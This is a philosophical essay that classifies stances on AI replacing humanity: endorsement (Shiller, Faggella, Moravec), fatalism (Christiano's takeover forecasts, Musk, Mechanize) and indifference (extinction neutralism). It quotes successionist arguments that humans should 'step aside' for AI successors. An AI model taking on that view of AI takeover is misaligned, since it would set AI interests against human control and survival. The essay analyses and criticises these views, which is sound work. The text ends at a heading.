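The Future Beneficence Principle is hard to justify because our choices affect who will be born. If we burn fuel that makes the next century miserable, the people who suffer might never have existed under a cleaner policy, so it is unclear that we have made any of them worse off. Most of us still think burning the fuel is wrong. Shiller calls the rule against lowering future well-being the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, and argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. When our choices affect who will exist, a ban on lowering well-being can only mean a ban on choosing a lower level over a higher one, which seems to be the same as a duty to choose the higher. He adds that almost every policy does some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything unless benefits counted too.

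The point about policies proves less than Shiller needs. Benefits might make up for harms without giving us a reason to create happy beings. A person who thinks this could approve of a dam that helps many future people and harms a few, yet feel no duty to create more happy people. Shiller can fall back on his other argument, which doesn't depend on offsetting, but a critic can still say that making the future worse than it might have been is bad only if someone is there to live badly. Shiller says skeptics could, as a last resort, hold that we owe future generations little, a view he considers interesting but extreme.

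The fourth premise is that we would lose little. Kulveit objects that most humans want their children to inherit the future. If so, giving up on human grandchildren would be a heavy loss. Shiller considers such attachments a bias toward our own species, comparable to bias toward one's own sex or race. But people would still be hurt by the disappointment even if their wish was parochial, so it should count as part of the loss. Shiller's better reply is that the loss only has to be small compared with the benefit, which could be a utopia for all the generations that follow.

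Kulveit also denies that living humans may make an extinction-level decision on behalf of everyone who might come later, and says that the main ways of carrying it out are force or trickery. Shiller has already ruled out force, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have human children. So if one person in ten kept having children, the species would survive, and nothing in his paper would justify stopping them. Shiller could reply that keeping the planet for humans is also a decision on behalf of others, the artificial creatures who would never exist. That seems fair, but this decision is less final, because humans who wait can change their minds later.

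Shiller is a conditional endorser, since his thesis applies only to successors with significantly better lives and a more efficient use of resources. He leaves open how strong the duty is, and writes that we might do nothing wrong by staying. He also invites skeptics to treat the argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion is evidence that one of the premises is false, so someone could teach the argument for years while dreading replacement. He makes his own preference clear elsewhere, calling replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species" and ending by saying that we need only have the grace to step out of the way. Given what he says about force, he would presumably still not press the hastening button.

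### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, is also a conditional endorser. He hopes for an AI that he calls a "worthy successor". In *Joscha Bach*, his interview with the cognitive scientist of that name, he describes his topic as the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future". To be worthy, a successor would have to be so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next.

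Faggella emphasizes two marks of worth, consciousness and autopoiesis. Consciousness matters because a universe run by machines that felt nothing might contain nothing good for anyone. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for self-creation, which he uses to mean that the successor should keep growing, acquire new powers and discover kinds of value that humans can't imagine. Neither a conscious machine that repeated one pleasant afternoon forever nor a brilliant optimizer with no inner life would meet both conditions. Shiller instead wants the successors to have excellent lives. The repeated afternoon might satisfy him if it were good enough, although his remarks about obstacles and diversity suggest otherwise.

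The title of Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, states a simpler condition: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". If that is Rees's considered view, he endorses AI successors on that one condition, and "should" means he is asking humans to give way, not merely permitting it. A title is weak evidence of his view, though, and consciousness may not be enough, since a conscious machine could be cruel.

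Faggella regards the present race to build advanced AI as reckless and wants to delay replacement until the successor is worthy. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a tweet in which he calls "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth, and another phrase of his about minds that stand above man "as man is above rodents". Wanting a delay is consistent with the tweet, which is about humans being in charge permanently rather than for a while longer.

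An example with invented numbers shows why an enthusiast would wait. Let a human future be worth 1, a worthy successor's future 1,000, and an unworthy successor's nothing. If the choice were now or never, someone with these values who cared only about the expected total would accept any chance of a worthy successor better than one in a thousand. But suppose rushing gives a 10% chance and waiting would raise it to 50%. Rushing is then worth 100 and waiting about 500. The case for delay comes almost entirely from the value of the successor rather than the value of the humans who continue in the meantime. Waiting also has dangers, such as nuclear war, which a commenter on Kulveit's post mentions. The case for delay is therefore weaker if the odds improve only slightly or a catastrophe is likely.

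Two people can both want to delay the replacement of humans by AI, even if one regards a permanent human future as a decent outcome and the other regards it as a waste. To tell them apart, one has to ask what each would want if a worthy successor turned out to be impossible. Their views on policy may not help. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella thinks there should be the right amount of AI regulation, which almost anyone could agree with.

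### Moravec and his mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about machine successors for two decades, and readers can judge his stance differently depending on which statement they read. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world. He returned to the subject in *The Age of Robots* (1993), in an interview with Wired that became Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), and in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*. The table shows which part of his stance each statement expresses.

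| Statement | Work | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity "swept away by the tide of cultural change" | *Mind Children* | Expectation |
| Our DNA will find itself "out of a job" | *Mind Children* | Expectation |
| We should help evolution to see further ahead | *Mind Children* | Evaluation, but of foresight |
| A "worthy successor", depending on your point of view | *The Age of Robots* | An evaluation he offers without adopting it |
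| People like him are mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder | *Superhumanism* | Expectation |
| Do we want more of the "same old human soap opera"? | *Superhumanism* | Evaluation |
| Robots "could displace us from existence" | *Preview* | Expectation |
| He is "not as alarmed as many" | *Preview* | Less concern than others have |
| The machines are humanity's "best hope for a long-term future" | *Preview* | Evaluation |
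| It "behooves us" to "bow out when we can no longer contribute" | *Preview* | Evaluation and recommendation |

The "swept away" passage is the most dramatic, but it doesn't state a preference. Moravec goes on to say that humanity's own artificial progeny will have usurped it, which describes them as both illegitimate rulers and natural heirs. He adds reassuringly that oblivion is not what awaits us, yet a person could write the whole passage in sorrow. At the end of the book he says the goal he has been arguing for is to use the partial sight we have acquired to guide evolution, which has been blind, toward better vision. That is a value judgment, but someone who wanted humans to stay in charge could agree with it.

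In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec talks of a worthy successor but also proposes ways to protect humans. He wants voters to keep even very superior robots in "disenfranchised bondage", with laws built into their characters, and to live on taxes from robot industry. He considers freely growing superintelligence too dangerous for Earth. People who want to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to give up their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment and leave the planet. He repeats the remark about a worthy successor, and most of these proposals, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Judging by these essays alone, he might want a long human retirement and have no settled preference about what comes after.

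Moravec's preference is clearer in the Wired interview. His question about the human soap opera implies the answer no, and he adds that we have surely played out most of the interesting scenarios already. He calls pushing toward expanded possibilities his purpose and the most productive use of his time. This puts him among the people who work for the future they prefer, although his daily work was on a robot that could find its way around a house. Some of the article's strongest wording comes from the interviewer, Charles Platt, who writes that extinction in our present form is, according to Moravec, the best thing we could hope for.

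Moravec hadn't given up effort, though his line about mosquitoes and a boulder could make him look like a fatalist. He was pushing the boulder in the direction it was already rolling. Elsewhere in the interview he puts the probability of his projection at "at least 50 percent", well short of inevitable. In the *Preview*, he calls the development of intelligent machines a near-term inevitability, barring cataclysms, but he presents human extinction only as something that could follow.

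Moravec's endorsement is harder to classify because he doesn't consider replacement "our demise", as Platt calls it. He replies that the robots will continue us just as children continue their parents. The *Preview* likewise explains that he isn't so worried because he considers the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". He also expects them to be able to re-create our whole civilization in simulation, with everyone in it. Without these beliefs, he may not have wanted machines to inherit anything. By the definitions used here he endorses replacement, because he wants biological humans to bow out, but his endorsement seems to depend on a belief that in some sense we will still be there.

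Affection for machines is poor evidence by itself that a writer endorses replacing humans with them. In *Rise of the Robots*, a Scientific American essay from around 2008, Moravec again called robots our "artificial progeny", but he described our human descendants living alongside them. The robots make most of the scientific discoveries, while the humans spend their days on social, recreational and artistic pursuits, like comfortable retirees.

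### Kulveit's charge of switching claims

Kulveit accuses successionists of often using motte-and-bailey arguments, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when criticized. According to Kulveit, the bold claim is that the forms of succession likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen in future and may even be desirable.

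Shiller's argument, if it works, supports the claim that some successor could be better than us, but it doesn't show what a race between companies will produce. To defend the outcome of such a race, someone would also have to show that the likely successors will be conscious, that their lives or projects will be worthwhile, and that the way they take over will be acceptable.

Kulveit doesn't name anyone who makes the switch, so readers have to check each case. Shiller doesn't make it, because he writes only about creatures we have designed to live well, though someone who cited him in defense of whatever AI comes along would be making it. The charge fits Faggella even less, because he wants delay precisely because the likely successor may be unworthy. It also doesn't fit people who make the bold claim openly and don't retreat to a weaker one. Page, as Tegmark reports him, thought that free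 digital minds would almost certainly turn out well. He may have been wrong, but he stated the bold claim openly. So does Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to speed up technology. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Jezos asserts that the universe favors matter that captures more energy and says that e/acc aims to help the process along, and he places no conditions on the successors.

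Moravec is a closer match. When he defends the idea of being replaced, he talks about children built in our image, which sounds as if loving parents had arranged the future. But in *Superhumanism* the machines that finally take over arise through accident and competition, after a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robot research division unsupervised in space. The *Preview* says that the future belongs to these "wild" intelligences, beyond our constraints. In *The Age of Robots* he gives reasons to expect decency from them: long-lived beings will want a reputation for trustworthiness, and some of their original laws will persist. But in the same essay he expects them to eat slower neighbors, possibly including humans who stay too long on Earth. His argument for the bold claim is therefore much weaker than the picture of parents and children makes it seem.

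Critics can make the opposite mistake of reporting that someone welcomes whatever the laboratories build next, when the person said only that a successor could be worthy. To avoid both mistakes, we can ask what the speaker would want if the successors we are likely to get were not the ones they described. In that case, Shiller's thesis wouldn't apply, and Faggella would want to wait. Someone who would go ahead anyway needs to defend the likely successors rather than the ideal ones.

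## Fatalism: forecasts, claims of inevitability and resignation

Some people, when asked to defend the successors we are likely to get, reply that it hardly matters, because the machines are coming anyway. That reply can contain up to four separate claims:

- *Likelihood*: AI will probably replace humans.
- *Inevitability*: AI will replace humans whatever anyone does.
- *Futility*: effort against replacement is therefore pointless.
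- *Acceptance*: we should make peace with replacement.

Fatalism combines the claim that an outcome is inevitable with the claim that resisting it is futile. It doesn't require accepting the outcome. None of the three ideas (inevitability, futility and acceptance) entails the next, although they sound like steps in one argument.

### Why the claims come apart

Likelihood is different from controllability. Suppose a leaking boat has a 90% chance of sinking if the passengers do nothing and a 10% chance if they bail. A forecaster who knows the passengers are lazy, and gives them one chance in ten of bailing, should put the overall chance of sinking at 82%. In general, if *s* is the chance that people make the effort, *a* the risk if they do and *b* the risk if they don't, the forecast is

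*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Controllability is the gap between *b* and *a*. For the boat it is eighty percentage points, but nobody could work that out from the 82% alone. An asteroid too big to deflect might have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting us, and the gap would be zero because nothing we did would change that chance. Forecasts about AI, like the one for the boat, include a guess about what people will do. A passenger who hears "82%" and stops bailing is treating a forecast that depends partly on his own effort as a fixed fact about the boat.

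Inevitability doesn't make effort pointless either, because an event can be certain while its timing and form are still open. Everyone will die, but people still take blood pressure pills to live longer. Someone who thinks machines are bound to replace us eventually could still try to delay it from 2035 to 2500, make sure it happens without violence, or influence what the machines are like. Effort would be pointless only if all of that were settled too, or if the person didn't care about any of it.

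People who think resistance is futile also don't have to accept the outcome. A prisoner who knows he will never get out may make peace with prison because anger wears him out, or refuse to because he thinks it would concede that his jailers were right. To conclude from futility that he should accept his situation, he must also judge that protest and distress do no good, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Someone can also accept an outcome without approving of it, as when a woman comes to terms with her husband's death without thinking it was a good thing.

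### The idle argument

The step from "it will happen" to "there is no point in trying" was already familiar to the Stoics. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which he wrote in 44 BC. Philosophers called it the "idle argument", he explains, because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all in life. His example concerns a sick person who is deciding whether to call a doctor:

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
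2. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

In the AI version, humanity is the patient and safety research is the doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought that fate governs everything, so he couldn't answer the idle argument by denying fate. According to Cicero, he replied that some outcomes are fated only together with other events, and he called these events "co-fated". It can't be fated that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at the Olympic games whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, your calling the doctor is as fated as your recovery. The idle argument goes wrong at the words "whether or not", because the fact that you will recover doesn't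 imply that you would have recovered without the doctor.

The idle argument can make people complacent as well as hopeless. If humans do keep control of their future, it may be only because researchers learned how to control AI or governments slowed its development. So even someone certain that humans will keep control couldn't conclude that this work is unnecessary.

Chrysippus's point also applies to replacement itself. Unlike an asteroid, which would arrive even if people did nothing, today's AI depends on people to design chips, build power stations and run training. So it can't be literally true that AI will replace us whatever anyone does, though it might become true later if machines could keep going without us. People usually mean that developers won't stop, which is a prediction about human choices and may well be right. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would carry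 on without it, but it doesn't follow that all the companies together couldn't stop.

Chrysippus showed that the idle argument is invalid, but he didn't show that any given effort will work. Doctors can't cure some illnesses, and treaties may be unable to restrain competition between companies and countries. But a fatalist who thinks they can't needs evidence about treaties and competition, not just certainty about the outcome.

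### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the passage at length. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that you or I would be as powerless to stop them as we are to stop the US military. In this forecast AI replaces humans in control, though he also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

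On its own, that sentence could come from a fatalist. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports it but omits Christiano's conclusion a few lines later that a takeover is "something we should be working incredibly hard to avoid". Readers learn that Christiano is alarmed, but not whether he thinks anyone can do anything about a takeover.

His numbers show that he does. In Wells's account, he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by sharply slowing development, but thought it would still be exceptionally high if they did. In the terms of the leaking boat, *b* is about 50% and *a* is somewhat less. He made the same distinction the following week on a podcast, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he put the risk over the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above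 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions.

Summaries of a conditional forecast can easily lose the condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps it, giving a 50% chance of disaster if we press ahead as fast as we can. The subtitle of Wells's article attributes to Christiano the claim that AI will probably kill most of us, which is stronger than the words quoted beneath it. In the quotation, there is an even chance of a takeover if development continues at full speed, and the deaths of "many people" are reasonably likely if a takeover happens. If "reasonably likely" meant 60%, the combined probability would be 30%. Christiano did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

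*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also had a specific effort in mind. He wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He estimated that fixing it would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

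His reason for pausing early shows that a takeover people could prevent this year might be beyond their control next year. If the laboratories waited until their models were much more powerful and then slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the models or the methods and race ahead. So anyone who calls a takeover inevitable should say when it becomes inevitable.

Christiano's forecast had got worse by then. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he warned that "most people could die" and, in the same announcement, took on a role at OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the danger, whereas a fatalist would have responded to a worse forecast by doing less.

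### Musk's statements from 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk has often commented on the subject, and his wording has changed. On August 3, 2014, he tweeted: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, "unfortunately", increasingly probable (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer starts up, loads the main system and then goes inactive.

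The tweet is a forecast made with regret. He calls the outcome "increasingly probable", which stops short of certainty, and "hope" and "unfortunately" show that he would prefer a different one. In another tweet that day he wrote that we need to be "super careful with AI", which suggests he thought that our actions could still make a difference.

In April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", leaving out the "hope", "unfortunately" and "just" of his 2014 tweet. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay on the two tweets, concludes that he has given up. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* goes further, claiming that he all but said the point of humanity is to produce an AI that would supplant it. The later tweet supports neither reading very well. Leaving out the regret doesn't retract it, especially when the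 tweet begins by referring to what he had said years earlier. The metaphor does suggest a purpose, since engineers write boot loaders to load something, but in 2014 he had used it for something he hoped was false.

Elon Musk's remark of July 2025 is closer to resignation. While presenting Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, he asked aloud whether AI would be bad or good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he predicted it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

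This is a mild form of acceptance. He doesn't say that the outcome is inevitable or that nobody can change it, and he isn't praising a bad one. He might only be curious, as a geologist might want to watch an eruption that she would have prevented if she could. The headline on Hetzner's article makes him sound gloomier than he was because it leaves out his forecast that AI would most likely be good. But he also called the speed of progress "a little terrifying" at the same event, so he hadn't stopped caring.

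By July 2026 he apparently sounded much more like a fatalist. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he told The Economist that superintelligent AI was now inevitable, that there was therefore no point in trying to stop or slow it, and that we might as well enjoy the ride. But the words are the outlet's paraphrase, and they concern the arrival of superintelligence, which would not by itself mean that AI had replaced humans.

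Some evidence also suggests that Musk hadn't given up on influencing the result. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of the same interview, reports that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten years, but also that he proposed having competing laboratories review each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. The summary is a weak source, but if it is accurate, Musk was fatalistic about the arrival of superintelligence and not about its outcome.

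Musk gave a similar answer to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) published it in Chinese translation, so his exact English words may have been different. He said he still thought AI might threaten humanity's existence, but that no individual could halt the global race. A person could therefore either watch or take part, and a participant might be able to steer the technology in a better direction. Saying that no individual can stop the race is much weaker than saying that nobody can, since governments or companies acting together might be able to. Even if no individual can stop it, joining it won't necessarily make it safer, and Musk had an interest in concluding that it might because he already owned an AI company.

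Earlier that month, Musk had suggested that being a boot loader for machine intelligence might count as success, twelve years after hoping that we weren't one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thought humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety.

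### Mechanize's argument for hurrying

The company Mechanize describes its goal as the full automation of the economy. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, wrote an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. In a passage quoted by the Cosmos Institute, they call the choice between creating AI agents that take over entire jobs and tools that only assist workers a false one, because the agents will be so much more useful that somebody will inevitably create them. In their view, all that anyone can decide is whether to "hasten this technological revolution" or leave it to somebody else.

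The passage is about labor, so it concerns replacement only in the mildest sense. Kulveit still describes the essay as advocating faster disempowerment of humanity, presumably because he thinks people who do no useful work won't keep their power for long. That may be true, but it is separate from the passage's claim about labor.

The essay's conclusion also depends on people being able to change the date of full automation. If one company can bring it forward, perhaps a government can push it back. Mechanize therefore treats the outcome as inevitable without treating effort as futile. Someone who dreaded full automation could accept the same forecast and campaign for delay, just as the regretful fatalist refuses to press the button that hastens replacement. To conclude that automation should be hastened, Mechanize needs a value judgment, such as that the benefits are worth having sooner.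 The Cosmos Institute paraphrases the argument as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", but being unable to beat them isn't enough reason to join them rather than do nothing.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the claim of inevitability denies human agency, and even the possibility that large groups could become better at acting together. He admits that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but thinks the trend is toward more coordination, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose its path through the "tech tree", the branching order in which inventions become possible.

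*Human Agency at Stake* concedes more to Mechanize, agreeing that people discover technologies more than they freely invent them, because natural laws and material needs constrain what can work. It then asks whether technological development leads every society to the same outcome. Nuclear power suggests that outcomes can differ. French and German physicists know the same things about reactors, but France gets most of its electricity from them, and Germany shut down its last ones in 2023.

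Mechanize could reply that Germany had other ways to make electricity, while a country that refused to automate would fall further behind its rivals every year. This is probably the best argument for inevitability, and it depends on the rivals failing to agree. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's four-step argument that succession is inevitable also relies on the lack of a global consensus. Kulveit shows that an agreement between rivals is possible in principle, but not that it will come in time. So the disagreement is about how well companies and governments can cooperate, which the usefulness of AI agents can't settle.

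### How resignation can turn into approval

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people adjust their wants to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. It happens without the person intending it, unlike the deliberate training to want less that the Stoics recommended.

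A person who would have liked a human future may likewise conclude that it is out of reach and then start finding fault with it. She decides that humans are cruel and petty, and have had their turn anyway. She now thinks less of a human future because she no longer expects one. In the earlier formula, *H* has fallen because *d* is zero. But whether we can prevent replacement doesn't affect how good a human future would be.

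Elster also suggests that adaptive preferences can be recognized because they tend to reverse when the lost option comes back, while preferences that come from learning and experience tend to last. So one could tell the person that replacement is preventable. If she stops approving of it, she was resigned and had talked herself into liking what she expected. If she still approves, she is an endorser, however she became one. The test can fail, because someone who has praised machine successors in public for ten years may stick to that position out of pride.

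The Arena essay seems to follow this route. Early on, it concedes that there is probably nothing humans can do to ensure that superintelligent AI goes well for them. Soon afterwards, it calls being a boot loader "not necessarily bad" and compares us to immigrants who left their cultures at Ellis Island to give their children a better life. It then proposes that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. It admits that having a purpose isn't enough, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's example that if aliens had bred us for food, we would have a purpose, but few of us would embrace it. People also want a meaning of life to comfort them and to put them on the side of good, and the essay recommends superintelligence partly because it seems to do both.

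This is the reverse of sour grapes, because the essay praises an outcome we can't avoid instead of disparaging one we can't have. But the order of an essay's paragraphs doesn't show which idea its writer believed first. The essay also argues, without relying on resignation, that greater minds would be better placed to find whatever meaning the universe has. Musk's change of tone is similarly hard to interpret. He may have come to like what he couldn't stop, changed his mind on the merits, or found the new view better for business.

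Kulveit applies a similar idea to whole populations in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that ideas spread partly because they relieve inner conflict, and that AI creates a lot of it. AI's builders want to see themselves as good despite the danger. Others are sad about becoming obsolete, or dread a future without anything of value. People also want to be on the winning side, and many have learned to equate technology with progress. An ideology can relieve all of this by assuring people that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks claims of inevitability help by making our obsolescence look like "destiny rather than defeat".

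The builders in this account differ from Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them. An engineer at an AI company can resign. Believing that the machines would arrive without her may relieve her guilt more than her disappointment, because her own contribution then seems to make no difference. That relief gives her a motive to believe the machines are inevitable.

Inner conflict can't explain successionism by itself. Kulveit mentions other beliefs that relieve the conflict, such as the belief that the risk is not so high or that the good guys should build advanced AI first. He considers successionism one of the less common results. So the theory doesn't predict which engineers will welcome replacement and which will decide there is nothing to worry about. Some successionists may never have felt the conflict. Moravec was writing about machine heirs in 1988, long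 before anyone could feel guilty about working at a company like OpenAI.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that such forces are powerful and underrated, but he objected in a comment that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. He wanted three posts instead of one: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of why successionism spreads. He also thought someone could write much the same post about "AI safety". On this view, Kulveit had given one side of a dispute a new way to attack the other, a more sophisticated version of calling people who worry about AI neurotic.

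Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom, and had notes on them, but others had already written good posts on the subject. He added that readers were confused about the point of the theory when he explained it without an example. He accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one. His reply could also have pointed to his appendix of counterarguments, though it comes at the end, and Ngo's complaint was partly about the order.

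Ngo seems right that the psychology can't refute successionism. Shiller's premises are true or false regardless of how he felt when he wrote them, and Kulveit set out to explain why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. Kulveit added in his reply that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, a reader who finds successionism less attractive after reading his post has learned little about whether it is false.

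Psychology is more relevant to classifying someone's stance, because the stance depends on what the person wants and whether they would still want it if they had a choice. But a motive is hard to detect in a short quotation, and regretful fatalists can have one too, since nobody can blame them for not trying to stop a disaster if nothing can prevent it.

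## Indifference: equal value, lack of care, disbelief and indecision

A regretful fatalist minds a great deal that AI will replace humans. Other people say the prospect doesn't bother them, but they can mean different things by this. Suppose someone asks four colleagues whether they mind that machines may one day take humanity's place, and all four shrug. Ana has concluded that a future of contented machines would be exactly as good as a future of contented people. Ben takes no interest in anything that happens after his death. Chloe doesn't worry about it because she thinks it will never happen. Dev has gone back and forth for years and still can't say which future would be better.

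Only Ana and Ben are indifferent by the definitions used here. In the formula *w* × *d* × (*H* − *R*) > *c*, Ana's *H* − *R* is zero and Ben's *w* is close to zero. Chloe may put *H* far above *R*, but her *d* is zero because she thinks there is no risk to reduce. The fatalist's *d* is also zero, but because he thinks replacement is certain whatever anyone does. Dev can't give *H* − *R* a value.

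A few more questions would tell them apart. If Chloe imagines that she is wrong and finds the idea horrifying, her calm came from her forecast, like that of Tegmark's techno-skeptics. Ana and Ben both stay calm, but they would react differently to the news that the machines will feel nothing. Ana would have to reconsider, because her comparison assumed that the machines were contented. Ben would still not care, and Dev would want to know how anyone had found out.

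Real people can combine these attitudes. In an online debate, one opponent of successionism wrote that they felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs, since neither was "us". They cared about staying alive but not about having descendants. Asked whether they would therefore toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, they replied that they didn't plan to have children, and that today's robots weren't generally superior to babies and probably weren't conscious. Their lack of attachment sounds like Ben, but they also compared robots with babies, as Ana would. Equal attachment doesn't imply equal value, since I may feel equally little for two strangers and still think that one has the better life.

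Short remarks leave more room for doubt. Peter Thiel hesitated over whether the human race should endure, saying "Well, I don't know". Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) calls this a "Freudian slip", but he may just have been undecided. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher from a major AI company who said over drinks that it would be fine if no humans survived. He explained that AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with it. He sounds indifferent, but his reason is that something he values would survive. He might mind if the successors forgot everything human. He might also mind on a personal level, for instance if he has children.

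### Extinction neutralism

Torres's term *extinction neutralism* describes a narrower kind of indifference. In a newsletter quoted by Naked Capitalism, Torres defines it as the view that "it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumanity arrives", in contrast to pro-extinctionism, which holds that posthumans should replace our species. Until posthumans arrive, on this view, our survival matters enormously because only humans can create them, so a neutralist would be appalled if an asteroid killed everyone next week. In Truthdig, Torres compares the role this view gives our species to that of a placenta, which is disposable after the birth.

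To make the difference exact, let *B* be the value of a future with both humans and posthuman successors, and *N* the value of a future with neither. *R*, as before, is the value of a future with successors only. Someone who wants humans gone holds that *R* > *B*. Shiller comes close to this, because he thinks humans would use up resources that artificial creatures could put to better use. An extinction neutralist holds that

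*B* = *R* > *N*.

That leaves open how the neutralist ranks *H*, if *H* means a future that stays human forever, without posthumans. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres places somewhere between neutralism and pro-extinctionism, has written that preserving humanity forever as it now is might "squander our legacy". Someone who agrees, and who would accept AIs as the posthumans, prefers replacement to a future that stays human, but may be indifferent between replacement and a shared future. The same person can therefore be classed as an endorser or as indifferent, depending on which human future replacement is compared with.

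Torres illustrates neutralism with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to Torres, Goertzel suggests that "legacy humans" could persist into the posthuman era. Torres imagines posthumans keeping these humans in pens, like gorillas in a zoo, or feeding them daily as pets, and says it wouldn't much matter whether this happened or humans disappeared. Torres adds that our survival would be as irrelevant to the posthuman world as the white rhino's is to our economy.

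The pens and pets seem to be Torres's addition. In *What Is Cosmism?*, Goertzel (2010) used the phrase "legacy humans" in a list of ten convictions adapted from one by the futurist Giulio Prisco. There it refers to people without the deeper states of awareness that technology is supposed to bring. Goertzel also predicts in the list that some people will "continue to be humans", with far more options than we have now, while others grow into new forms of intelligence. Elsewhere on the page, he writes that his own philosophy may one day look as silly as every other "legacy human" philosophy. He doubts he would shed any tears for it, but this is indifference to a set of ideas rather than to people.

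Goertzel would probably accept part of Torres's description. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace reports Goertzel's view that some people will choose to remain broadly human, without most of the pains, while others will want to fuse as completely as they can with a "superhuman god-mind", and that there is nothing wrong with either choice. So Goertzel might not mind if the species ended because everybody freely chose the god-mind.

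But he does seem to mind what happens to the people who stay. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, argues for building AI with compassion and raising our "mind children" well, and worries that mass unemployment on the way there could bring terrorism and fascist crackdowns. As early as 2004, Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* had a section on creating "volition-respecting" AI, which suggests that people's choices mattered to him. A teacher may not mind whether any of her pupils take up the violin and still be furious if someone smashes the violins. (Goertzel also told Chace that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to us, but that is a forecast about the machine's attitude, not a statement of his own.)

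Torres's evidence about other people is weaker. In the newsletter, Torres guesses that Sam Altman "wouldn't object" to uploaded minds taking over the world, and concludes that Altman is at the very least an extinction neutralist. Torres bases this on Altman's expectation that uploading will become possible in his lifetime and his signing up with a startup, Nectome, to have his brain preserved for it. This suggests that Altman would like to survive, even as an upload, but it is little evidence of whether he would mind the rest of us disappearing. In a 2023 interview that Torres quotes in Truthdig, Altman described the bad outcome of advanced AI as "lights out for all of us".

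Ord might reject the label for a different reason. He expects that reaching our full potential would involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres acknowledges that Ord never says our species should then die out, though he thinks the practical result would be much the same. But the word "us" suggests that Ord regards the transformed beings as a continuation of humanity. If so, Ord isn't indifferent to whether humanity survives, but he disagrees with Torres about what would count as its survival.

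### The small-improvement test

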